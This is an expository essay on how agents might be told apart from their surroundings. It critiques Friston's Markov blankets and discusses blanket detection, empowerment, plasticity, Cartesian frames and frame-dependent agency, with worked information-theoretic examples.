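Friston tested the idea on a simulated soup of 128 particles. Each has a position and three chemical quantities that fluctuate chaotically. A third of the particles, picked at random, can't influence the chemistry of others, while the other two thirds affect the chemistry of any particle within a distance of 1. Particles attract one another when their chemistry is synchronized and otherwise repel. A pull towards the centre keeps them together.

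After 2,048 simulated seconds, he recorded which particles came close enough to interact during the last 256. He picked the eight most interconnected particles as the inside and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. The inside particles formed a small cluster, surrounded by active particles and then sensory ones. He compares this arrangement to a cell.

He then used the chemistry of the inside particles to predict the movements of the 82 external ones. For comparison, he reversed the external record, which destroys any real link to the inside particles' chemistry. Five external particles gave a better fit than the best one in the reversed record, a result with a probability of about 0.0005 of happening by chance. The particle he predicted best was the furthest from the inside.

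This is good evidence that inside and outside were correlated, but weaker evidence that the inside was modelling anything. The chemical record used for each prediction covered the 16 seconds after the movement as well as the 16 seconds before it. Friston compares the effect to two pendulum clocks that synchronise because they hang from the same beam, which happens without either clock having a model of the other.

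In the last test, Friston stopped the internal, active or sensory particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. The cluster fell apart within 512 seconds in each case, while an undisturbed one held together. He sees this as evidence that the cluster maintains itself. The result shows that the cluster, unlike a rock, depends on its own activity, but the rules of the soup make this likely for any cluster, since particles attract each other only when their chemistry is synchronised.

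He also fixed the number of inside particles in advance and inferred the blanket from the network of contacts. He doesn't report checking whether the blanket made inside and outside independent.

### Too many blankets

By Pearl's rule, the blanket of any cell in the Game of Life at any moment consists of 9 cells one step earlier, 9 cells one step later, and 24 nearby cells at the same moment. This holds whether the cell is part of a glider or in an empty corner of the grid.

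Friston acknowledged the problem in 2013. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells, and he thought there were probably uncountably many blankets in the universe. He suggested that living things might have blankets with unusually low entropy, but pointed out that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He added that living things also move among their possible states while returning to a limited number of them, but a rock that warms every day and cools every night also does this.

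Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, agree that the definition is too broad to be useful by itself. In their view, a blanket marks just one of the possible ways to divide a system in two. They add a rule of parsimony, which favours the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose, but it means that the blanket definition, which was supposed to find the boundary, can't do so without a second principle.

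Whether a blanket exists also depends on what the observer records. Suppose someone reads the middle switch of the chain with an instrument that is wrong 10% of the time. Given that reading, the inside and outside switches still share 0.09 bits of information, so the recorded variable isn't a blanket, even though the switches work as before.

### A boundary in the model or in the cell?

Once you know both parents' genes, knowing the grandparents' genes doesn't help you further predict which genes a child will inherit. The parents' genes therefore screen off the grandparents' genes from the child's, but they aren't a physical boundary around the child.

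In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. They argue that researchers have confused the two and used the reputation of Pearl's mathematics to support claims about what exists.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing randomly over time. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) finds the distinction useful but treats it as a continuum, because assumptions about boundaries are often part of what a model is meant to explain. The first reply may be right about the mathematics, but that doesn't show that a blanket in a model matches a boundary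 in nature.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies Beck and Ramstead's method to a cup and its user, more clearly separates Pearl's mathematics, Friston's physical interpretation and the algorithm that finds the blanket. The technical derivations use only the mathematics and the algorithm, so the physical interpretation needs separate support. That interpretation explains why someone might take the result for a physical surface.

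A cell membrane has such support, because biologists can see it, puncture it and watch the contents leak out. But they have to find the cell before they can gather this evidence, and the blanket was supposed to help in cases where nobody knows where the boundary is.

### The disputed steps

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that publications on the theory define blankets differently. The 2013 paper uses the pattern of influences in the table above, while later papers require the internal and external states to be independent at a single moment, given the blanket's state at that moment. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples showing that neither condition implies the other.

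The single-moment definition fails for a system that remembers what it has sensed, which is a problem because we expect most agents to do so. Suppose an outside switch keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step. A sensor copies it one step late and is wrong 10% of the time, and an inside switch copies the sensor one step after that. The inside switch has no direct link to the outside, but it still provides 0.05 bits about the outside to someone who knows the sensor's present value, because it holds an earlier reading and two noisy readings are better than one.

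*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the assumption that missing connections produce a blanket to Pearl's networks without loops, and questions it for systems out of equilibrium, which include living things.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) instead defines blankets over entire histories. This works for the switch with a memory, because the sensor's whole history determines what the inside switch does, so the outside's history adds no information about it. It also removes the need to assume a steady state. Beck and Ramstead agree that systems with the right pattern of influences generally don't have a blanket in their steady state but do have one over their histories. Defining blankets over histories makes them easier to find, which helps with the cell but worsens the problem of having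 too many blankets.

Biehl and colleagues also dispute the step from blankets to beliefs. In his 2013 proof, Friston shows that the difference between the belief and the true probabilities has a slope of zero, and concludes that the difference is zero. But any constant difference has a slope of zero, even a large one. They also show by counterexample that the central free energy result is false if, as the 2013 paper states, the belief depends only on the internal states. If the belief may also depend on the blanket, the result is trivially true, because one can define the belief as the true probabilities.

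Some later papers add an assumption that removes certain circulating movements. Biehl and colleagues prove that this assumption, combined with the 2013 pattern of influences, also prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the internal states, so "sensory" is no longer a good name for them. They leave open whether anyone can repair the argument. Their objections don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

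In their 2022 version, Friston and colleagues close the gap by definition. They define the belief encoded by the most likely internal history as the true probability of the external histories, given the blanket's history. This requires each blanket history to have its own most likely internal history. The result then follows, but because the belief is correct by definition, we learn little from it about how well the system represents anything.

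Another critique, by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, concerns linear systems. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge that it identifies an ambiguity in the theory's equations but say that it misinterprets surprise and free energy. They also say that the discussion around it improved their understanding of the theory's scope.

### Rocks and black holes

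The online post *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* is generally favorable to the approach and uses blankets to describe goals as strong expectations that an agent acts to fulfil. For example, people expect to be well hydrated, so they drink. But the post notes that rocks also have clear boundaries, which usually outlast those of living things. It describes rocks as too independent of their surroundings to be interesting, whereas people constantly exchange information with the world.

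The post considers defining agents by how much information crosses their blankets, with a lower limit to exclude rocks and an upper limit to exclude pure noise. However, the post expresses doubt that this adequately describes agents nested within families, companies and countries. The definition also can't separate the crab from the rock on the beach, wherever the limits are set, because each received 2.217 bits a day from its environment.

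A reader replied that a rock's boundary isn't so robust, because a hammer blow can destroy its blanket. A person would be injured but would still exist, the reader argued, because people act to keep themselves within certain limits. The point about action is stronger than the point about robustness, since plenty of rocks would survive a blow that would kill a person, but no rock does anything to recover from one.

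In another online discussion, a commenter argued that a rock has a lasting boundary but no informational interior. Anything that pushes on the surface also moves the inside, so the rock is "all blanket", and cutting off a layer exposes more rock. A cubic metre of air has many internal states but no lasting boundary, and a living thing has both. Beck and Ramstead likewise write that a rigid body has no internal states as such.

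Another commenter objected that one can also draw a blanket around a rock's surface, since the inside is independent of the outside given the surface. The same commenter tests definitions of agency by asking whether they would make a black hole an agent. If having an interior means that the inside isn't a direct copy of what came through the surface, a black hole seems to qualify. The first commenter replied that a black hole might be an agent in the same sense as the whole universe, which amounts to accepting the counterexample.

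The claim that rocks have no interior is reasonable if an observer records their movement, but it fails if the observer records their temperature. On a cold evening, a boulder's core can still be warm from the afternoon sun after its surface has cooled. The core then carries information about the day's weather that the present surface temperature doesn't, much as the inside switch kept an earlier reading of its sensor.

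The reader who brought up the hammer recommended the 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues for telling people from rocks. It uses "particle" for anything with internal states and a blanket, and distinguishes several kinds:

| Kind of particle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states |
| Active | It has active states |
| Conservative | It is active, and random fluctuations in its own states are negligible |
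| Strange | It is conservative, and its active states don't influence its internal states directly |

Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example of the inert kind. Without active states, the inside can't affect the outside, so nobody can observe whether it is inferring anything. They say this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about minds can apply only to active particles. A strange particle must infer its own actions from what it senses, as a person might feel whether their foot has landed on the stair. They suggest that strange particles may be the right kind for describing agents.

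This answers the black hole case but works less well for the rock. Suppose a rock has an outer layer, a second layer and a core, and heat passes only between neighbours. The air affects the outer layer directly, and the core affects the second layer directly. The outer layer then meets the conditions for sensory states and the second layer meets those for active states, so a rock warming in the sun appears to be an active particle. It isn't a "strange" particle, because the second layer heats the core directly.

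A thermostat, however, has the causal structure of a strange particle, because its heater affects its controller only by warming the room, which the thermometer then registers. The classification therefore distinguishes a person from a rock but not from a thermostat.

### Searching for blankets in data

No ordinary boundary is a perfect blanket. Heat and radiation pass through a cell membrane, and nobody can record every detail of it. A practical search therefore has to tolerate some leakage:

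$$I(\text{inside};\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket}) \le \varepsilon$$

The observer has to choose $\varepsilon$. The chain of switches, read with the faulty instrument, would pass if $\varepsilon$ were 0.1 bits and fail if it were 0.05.

A programmer has tried this relaxed test on unlabelled recordings. The program discards variables that hardly change, groups the rest by their mutual information, and checks whether each group has a blanket with an acceptably small leak. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then labels the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

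The programmer ran the program on simple simulated controllers that shared an environment. When controllers competed for resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also misclassified variables that rarely changed, so the programmer altered the controllers to avoid such variables. In principle, the method would also treat separate solar panels as a single agent if they responded identically to sunlight.

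The programmer accepts that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. The mergers are the most worrying result, because agents in the real world constantly interact, and their interactions are often why an observer wants to find them.

Beck and Ramstead instead look for blankets that can move. Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame couldn't have a blanket, because its molecules disperse almost at once. Beck and Ramstead reply that a flame's boundary can be made of different matter from one moment to the next, so their method can follow things whose parts change, as a glider's do.

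The algorithm labels every element at every moment as object, boundary or environment. An element's label can change, but it can't go from environment to object without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm also assumes that a few large-scale variables govern all the elements that share a label. It then looks for the labels and variables that best explain the data, favoring simple explanations. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each example and reported the run with the best score.

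One example was a burning fuse. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the burning section as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but those runs scored lower.

Another example was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method with fixed blankets always picked the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm usually picked whichever balls were moving as the object, and the boundary existed only for an instant during each collision. In the next most common result, the stationary balls were the boundary, and a moving ball was labeled the object when it was on one side and the environment when it was on the other.

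Both descriptions of the cradle make sense, but they identify different objects, neither of which is an agent. When a single point moved chaotically between two regions, the algorithm labeled it "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. Beck and Ramstead don't claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance, only that good ones help with prediction and compress the data. The algorithm can therefore suggest candidates for agency, but another criterion is needed to determine which of them are agents.

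Beck and Ramstead's last example was a simulated cell. A random mixture of particles gathers into a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating, tail-like structures. They wanted the algorithm to find the cell's parts, so they allowed for up to 11 objects and set it to favour compact ones. It found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

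These labels describe the stages sensibly, but they count the membrane as two objects, one before it develops its tails and one after. To recognise a single membrane, the method would also have to show that the earlier object became the later one. Self-predictability was designed to address this question of persistence through time, which a blanket leaves open.

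## A robot that makes decisions: control, usable information and the choice of boundary

Self-predictability counts every bit of information, whether or not the system can use it. The commenter who asked about stable objects under *ACI#6* also wrote that a person now shares a lot of information with the same person ten minutes later, but that most of it concerns things the person isn't aware of and can't use in making decisions.

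### Information that a decision can use

Suppose delivery robots are divided equally among eight buildings, each with a different floor plan. Every robot has its building's plan printed on its back, where its camera can't see it. The printed plan alone gives a robot 3 bits of self-predictability, but those bits can't affect where it turns. If an engineer copies the plan into the robot's memory and rubs off the printed one, self-predictability stays the same, but the robot can now use the plan to find the lift.

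Being able to read the plan isn't enough either, because the robot's program might never use it. An experimenter could check by loading another building's plan and seeing whether the robot takes different turns. *ACI#6* has no such test. It treats mutual information as an upper limit on what a system could know, calculated as if computing power were unlimited. The commenter argues that this limit can be far above the amount of information any decision uses.

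Pyinya replied that the objection assumes an atom-like agent, which takes in information and decides at a single point. On this view, a real agent has layers, like an onion. The heart keeps beating because of its own past state, and changes its rate in response to things outside it. A cell runs its metabolism, and the brain produces signals from its past state and new sensory input. All these layers decide in parallel, so the brain uses only a small part of the information the whole agent uses, and awareness covers only a small part of that information.

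This answers part of the objection. A robot's battery regulator uses the voltage even if its route planner can't read it, so information that is useless to one part may guide another. But no layer reads the plan on the robot's back, and the score still includes it. The reply also uses the word "decision" too broadly. If a heartbeat is a decision because it depends on the heart's past state and on outside conditions, then a boulder cooling in the evening air decides its temperature in the same sense. Pyinya's onion has no distinct decision-maker. That suits a theory that describes agents from the outside, but it doesn't help the commenter distinguish what a person does from what merely happens in them.

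### Agents inside the world

Most formal theories do say where decisions happen, because they give the agent one fixed channel for observations and another for actions.

*ACI#6* takes its objection to this picture, including the comparison with a video game, from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019). Their player, Alexei, can compare what different button presses would do, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. A second character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and she can reason about and alter herself.

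This makes it hard to say what Emmy's choosing consists of. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To work out what taking the $5 would lead to, she would normally divide the probability of taking it and getting a particular result by the probability of taking it. Both are zero, so the answer is undefined. An outside observer who relies on mutual information has the same problem. If every Emmy in the ensemble takes the $10, her action has no entropy and shares no information with anything, so the observer can't tell what it controls.

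If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy might think she controls one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines embedding precisely by treating the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent. The agent is then part of its world, but the paper still characterises it by its inputs and outputs, so someone has to specify where those are.

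### Starting from choice

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, take free choice as their basic building block. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives an outcome for every pair. One of their examples is a driver choosing a route, where the outcomes are numbers for how much she likes each result:

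| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver chooses the row, and the weather determines the column. Swapping the rows and columns gives another frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment.

Each frame divides up the world in one of many possible ways. An observer can treat a corporation, its sales department or a single sales rep as an agent, and the framework defines exactly when one agent is a subagent of another. The definition also applies to the same agent at different times. Someone who has made a commitment has fewer options than before, so they count as a subagent of their earlier self.

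All of this is useful once someone has settled what the options are, but the definition accepts any two sets. If the rows were a rock's eight possible shapes and the columns were the weather, the rock would formally be an agent that chooses its shape. We reject this frame because we don't believe a rock has options, and that belief has to come from outside the framework.

*ACI#6* tries to do without choice, because Pyinya thinks that formalising it for an embedded agent is as hard as formalising free will. Pyinya attributes an individual's feeling of choosing to survivorship bias. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring aircraft where the returning ones showed the least damage, because most planes hit there never came back. Similarly, an individual can remember only histories in which it survived. It finds no outside cause for the rules that only its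 body seems to follow, such as staying below 1,000 kelvin, and concludes that it has a goal and has made a choice.

The explanation may account for some of the feeling. But a person who pulls a hand out of a fire and a person who has never been near one both have a history without burns, even though only the first acted to prevent them.

### A robot that seeks predictable variety

With robots, at least, the channels are easy to find, because an engineer has wired up the sensors and motors. A researcher can therefore build a robot that tries to raise the self-predictability of its own sensor readings. For one time step, with $O_t$ as the reading at time $t$, this predictive information is

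$$I(O_t;O_{t+1}) = H(O_{t+1}) - H(O_{t+1}\mid O_t)$$

The robot's readings must be varied to make the first term large and predictable to make the second small. They vary too little if the robot stands still, and they become too hard to predict if it twitches at random.

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, gave simulated robots a one-layer neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a second network that learns to predict the next readings. After every step, a fixed rule adjusts the first network to increase an estimate of predictive information over a window of two steps. The window is short because the robots' behaviour keeps changing, so long-run probabilities would be little use. The rule uses no random numbers and specifies no task for the robots.

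Martius and colleagues simplified the derivation of the rule by assuming that the prediction errors don't depend on the controller, which let them drop the predictability term. As a result, the rule amplifies small disturbances and pushes the robot out of whatever pattern it has settled into. They show this with a single neuron that has two stable states. The rule keeps weakening the neuron's current state until that state disappears and the neuron jumps to the other one, where the process starts again.

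One of their robots, the Armband, is a flexible loop with 18 joints. Each joint has its own neuron, which receives only that joint's position. The motors are too weak to hold the loop in a circle, so it can't roll like a wheel, and with fixed controllers it never travelled far. When the rule adjusted the neurons fast enough, the loop started rolling, climbed over obstacles and reversed at walls, although nobody had programmed the joints to cooperate. It stopped when the researchers switched the rule off and moved again when they switched it back on.

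The other robot was a humanoid with 17 joints. The researchers put it on flat ground, hung it from a bungee cord, attached it to a high bar, or dropped it into a narrow pit, and let it move for 40 simulated minutes from each of three starting poses. Its network's settings ended up grouped by environment, and those from the pit were the most distinct. Over short periods its movements followed a few coordinated patterns, and over longer periods it went through many such patterns.

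Martius and colleagues consider an agent autonomous in the "genuine" sense only if all variation in its actions comes from its own internal laws, and they count a random number generator as alien to the agent. The humanoid does well by that standard, but the researchers wrote its law, and nothing in that law favours staying upright or keeping a battery charged.

The experiments also don't show that high predictive information is a sign of agency. A pendulum's position and speed vary constantly and predict their own future very well, yet the pendulum has no rule for increasing its predictive information. A recording of a system's predictive information therefore can't show whether the system is working to raise it. Switching off the Armband's rule did show this, because the rolling stopped.

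### Empowerment: what a system could do

Another way to bring in action is to measure how much difference a system's actions can make to what it senses later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, call this empowerment. If $U_1,\dots,U_n$ are the next $n$ actions and $O_n$ is the sensor reading after the last of them, empowerment is

$$\max_{p(u_1,\dots,u_n)} I(U_1,\dots,U_n;O_n)$$

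The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible sequences of actions. In communication theory, this is the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the robot's motors through the world to its sensors. Unlike mutual information, capacity requires complete control over the channel's input, so it measures influence in only one direction.

Their example is a robot on an endless grid that can move to any of the four adjacent squares or stay put, and senses its own position. It can reach 5 squares in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits for two. For five steps it is 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby lowers the five-step figure slightly by blocking some paths. A box that the robot can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can then also determine where the box ends up. If the robot's sensors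 don't register the pushable box, the figure is 5.93 bits again. A robot with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has an empowerment of zero.

Self-prediction can be at its maximum when empowerment is zero. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be on any of eight squares in a ring, and can normally move one square either way or stay put. One such robot is locked in a crate that can't move.

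| Robot on the ring | Self-predictability of position | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Locked in a crate | 3 bits | 0 |
| Free, and always moves clockwise | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Free, and picks its move at random | 1.42 bits | 1.58 bits |

The locked crate's present position perfectly predicts its future position, but the crate controls nothing. The clockwise robot's position is equally predictable, though the robot could have gone elsewhere. Empowerment distinguishes the two cases because it depends on the moves available to the robot, while self-predictability depends on the moves it actually makes.

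Empowerment has a weakness as a test of agency, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is choosing the actions. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if nobody is at the wheel. The calculation assumes that the actions don't depend on anything else in the world, which Klyubin and colleagues call "free will", in their own quotation marks. Measuring control therefore brings in an assumption about choice, and someone still has to decide which events count as actions.

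### Plasticity: being open to influence

The original definition also requires the robot to fix all $n$ actions in advance, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes. A 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy allowed it to react along the way, by replacing mutual information with directed information:

$$I(U\to O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U_1,\dots,U_i;O_i\mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation, given the earlier observations. It is close to transfer entropy, but uses whole histories instead of single states.

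Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a version of empowerment that works for any two stretches of time. They also define its reverse, which they call plasticity. Plasticity is $I(O\to U)$, the influence of a robot's observations on its later actions. A robot has no plasticity if it always does the same thing or follows a fixed programme regardless of what it senses. Because agent and environment exchange signals symmetrically, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on his play is his plasticity.

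Their main theorem is that a robot can't have the maximum of both at once. Over the same period, the two directed amounts add up to the total information that the actions and observations share. With $n$ on/off actions and $n$ on/off observations, that total can't exceed $n$ bits, so each bit of influence in one direction lowers the maximum possible in the other by one bit. (The printed theorem counts one step fewer, which can't be right, because a lamp that copies a single random on/off command already carries 1 bit about it.) The limit applies only when both measures cover the same period, so a robot could alternate between learning and controlling.

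Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse gets the most new information but has no control. At the other end the lever works every time, and a mouse that keeps using it learns nothing about what the light would do by itself. In the rooms between, more control means less new information. A room only sets an upper limit on the mouse's plasticity, because a mouse that ignores the light has zero plasticity even at the random end.

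Abel and colleagues acknowledge a stranger consequence of the definition, which is that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. If a robot in a fixed maze turns left whenever it senses a wall ahead, its past actions already determine what it senses, so the readings add no information. The same program gets a positive score in a maze picked at random. Abel and colleagues reply that a fixed maze couldn't have been otherwise, and that measuring the effect on a robot with limited memory would help. The problem is much the same as with the single rock, which scored zero because its shape never varied.

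They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. We can test this on the four switches from earlier by treating each switch's value as its action and the other switch's value as its observation. The follower and the mixer have plasticity but no empowerment, the controller has empowerment but no plasticity, and the keeper has neither. The condition therefore correctly rules out all four as agents. But two switches that copy each other with probability 0.9 influence one another by 0.211 bits per step in each direction, so both would count as agents. The condition may well be necessary, but it is much too weak to be sufficient.

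### One robot, two boundaries

Every measure in this section needs a line between the robot and the world. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no fact about the system alone determines where the line goes, or whether the system is an agent at all. They begin with four conditions that philosophers and biologists have proposed for agency, and argue that each depends on a prior commitment:

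1. An agent is an individual, separate from its surroundings. But a person using a stick might include the stick or not. A learning program built on a neural network might include the whole network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as its best possible strategy change with the choice.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. One existing method finds such sources in a causal model, but its answer depends on which variables the modeller included.
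3. An agent has goals. But any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C can have the goal of outputting 20°C, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
4. An agent adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and isn't if only a change of rule does.

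Since agency requires all four, they conclude that it exists only relative to a "reference frame" that settles these commitments.

A robot arm with one joint shows how much the first commitment can matter. Its controller issues the command "up" or "down" and repeats its last command with probability 0.9. The motor carries out the command one step later, but 10% of the time it slips and does the opposite. A sensor reports the joint's true position.

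| | Motor outside the robot | Motor inside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the action | The command | The joint's movement |
| Empowerment | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Self-predictability | 0.531 bits | 0.742 bits |
| A slip is | Interference from the environment | The robot's own mistake |

The arm is the same in both columns. The humanoid raises the same question, because its network sends target angles while its sensors measure the actual angles, which can differ from the targets.

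Abel and colleagues' examples convincingly show that many cases allow more than one reasonable choice. They don't show that the choices are arbitrary, as the paper concludes, because that would require that nothing ever favours one choice over another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a definition of reference frames and a formal proof for later.

Depending on a frame also doesn't make something subjective. A train's speed depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but anyone who knows the other train's speed relative to the platform can convert one measurement into the other. Similarly, someone who knows how often the robot arm's motor slips can fill in both columns.

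### Do some boundaries predict better?

A realist about agents can reply that some boundaries are better than others, whatever the observer prefers. Suppose a lamp across the room flickers at random, and someone proposes that the arm's controller and the lamp together make up the agent, with the joint as part of its surroundings. Knowing the command reduces uncertainty about the joint from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, but knowing the lamp's state doesn't reduce it at all, whichever frame the observer chooses.

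Abel and colleagues allow for this reply. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat some systems as agents because doing so is useful, and suggest that one could turn it into a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The search for Markov blankets and the proposal to choose boundaries by semantic information both use roughly this kind of rule.

I think the reply is only moderately strong, partly because it handles the lamp much better than the motor. Both columns of the table describe the same commands, slips and movements, so they predict the joint equally well. A technician who replaces worn motors has reason to put the motor outside the controller, while a person standing next to the arm has reason to treat the whole arm as one robot. Prediction rules out most possible boundaries but can leave several, and the choice among those depends on what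 someone wants to know.

### The rolling stone and the bacterium

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a difference between agents and other things that doesn't depend on an observer. They start by contrasting an agent with a rolling stone, and propose that an agent simplifies *itself*. Its internal processes compress microscopic detail into a few large-scale variables (internal coarse-graining), and those variables then constrain its parts (downward causation). For example, a bacterium condenses its chemistry into a signal that controls how its flagella move.

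They also require a gap between how the system works and any model an observer makes of it, and the system has to generate this gap itself. They apply these conditions to seven cases:

| System | Compresses its own state | Large-scale state constrains the parts | Self-generated gap | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
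| Watt governor, which regulates an engine with spinning arms | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle, a cart with sensors wired to its motors | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Deep learning systems, including language models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximally |

Horibe and Suzuki assign every entry by argument rather than measurement. The stone, for example, fails because they judge, without a calculation, that it has no large-scale variable of its own. They name existing measures that could help, such as one for whether a large-scale description has a more coherent causal structure than the details beneath it, but they list as a limitation that such measures remain "external evaluations".

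Horibe and Suzuki's best evidence for the bacterium is an experiment on *E. coli*, which normally turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs low. When experimenters reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the constraint belongs to the organism's own organisation. But the change evolved in a population over many generations, so the experiment is better evidence about a lineage than about the single cell in the table.

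Deep learning systems meet the first two conditions but fail because people designed them to match an external objective. Martius's humanoid would presumably fail for the same reason, since researchers wrote the rule that drives it. Agency then depends partly on how a system's organisation came about. If an engineer built an exact molecular copy of a bacterium, it would swim and feed like the original, and no one could tell the two apart by measuring their present workings.
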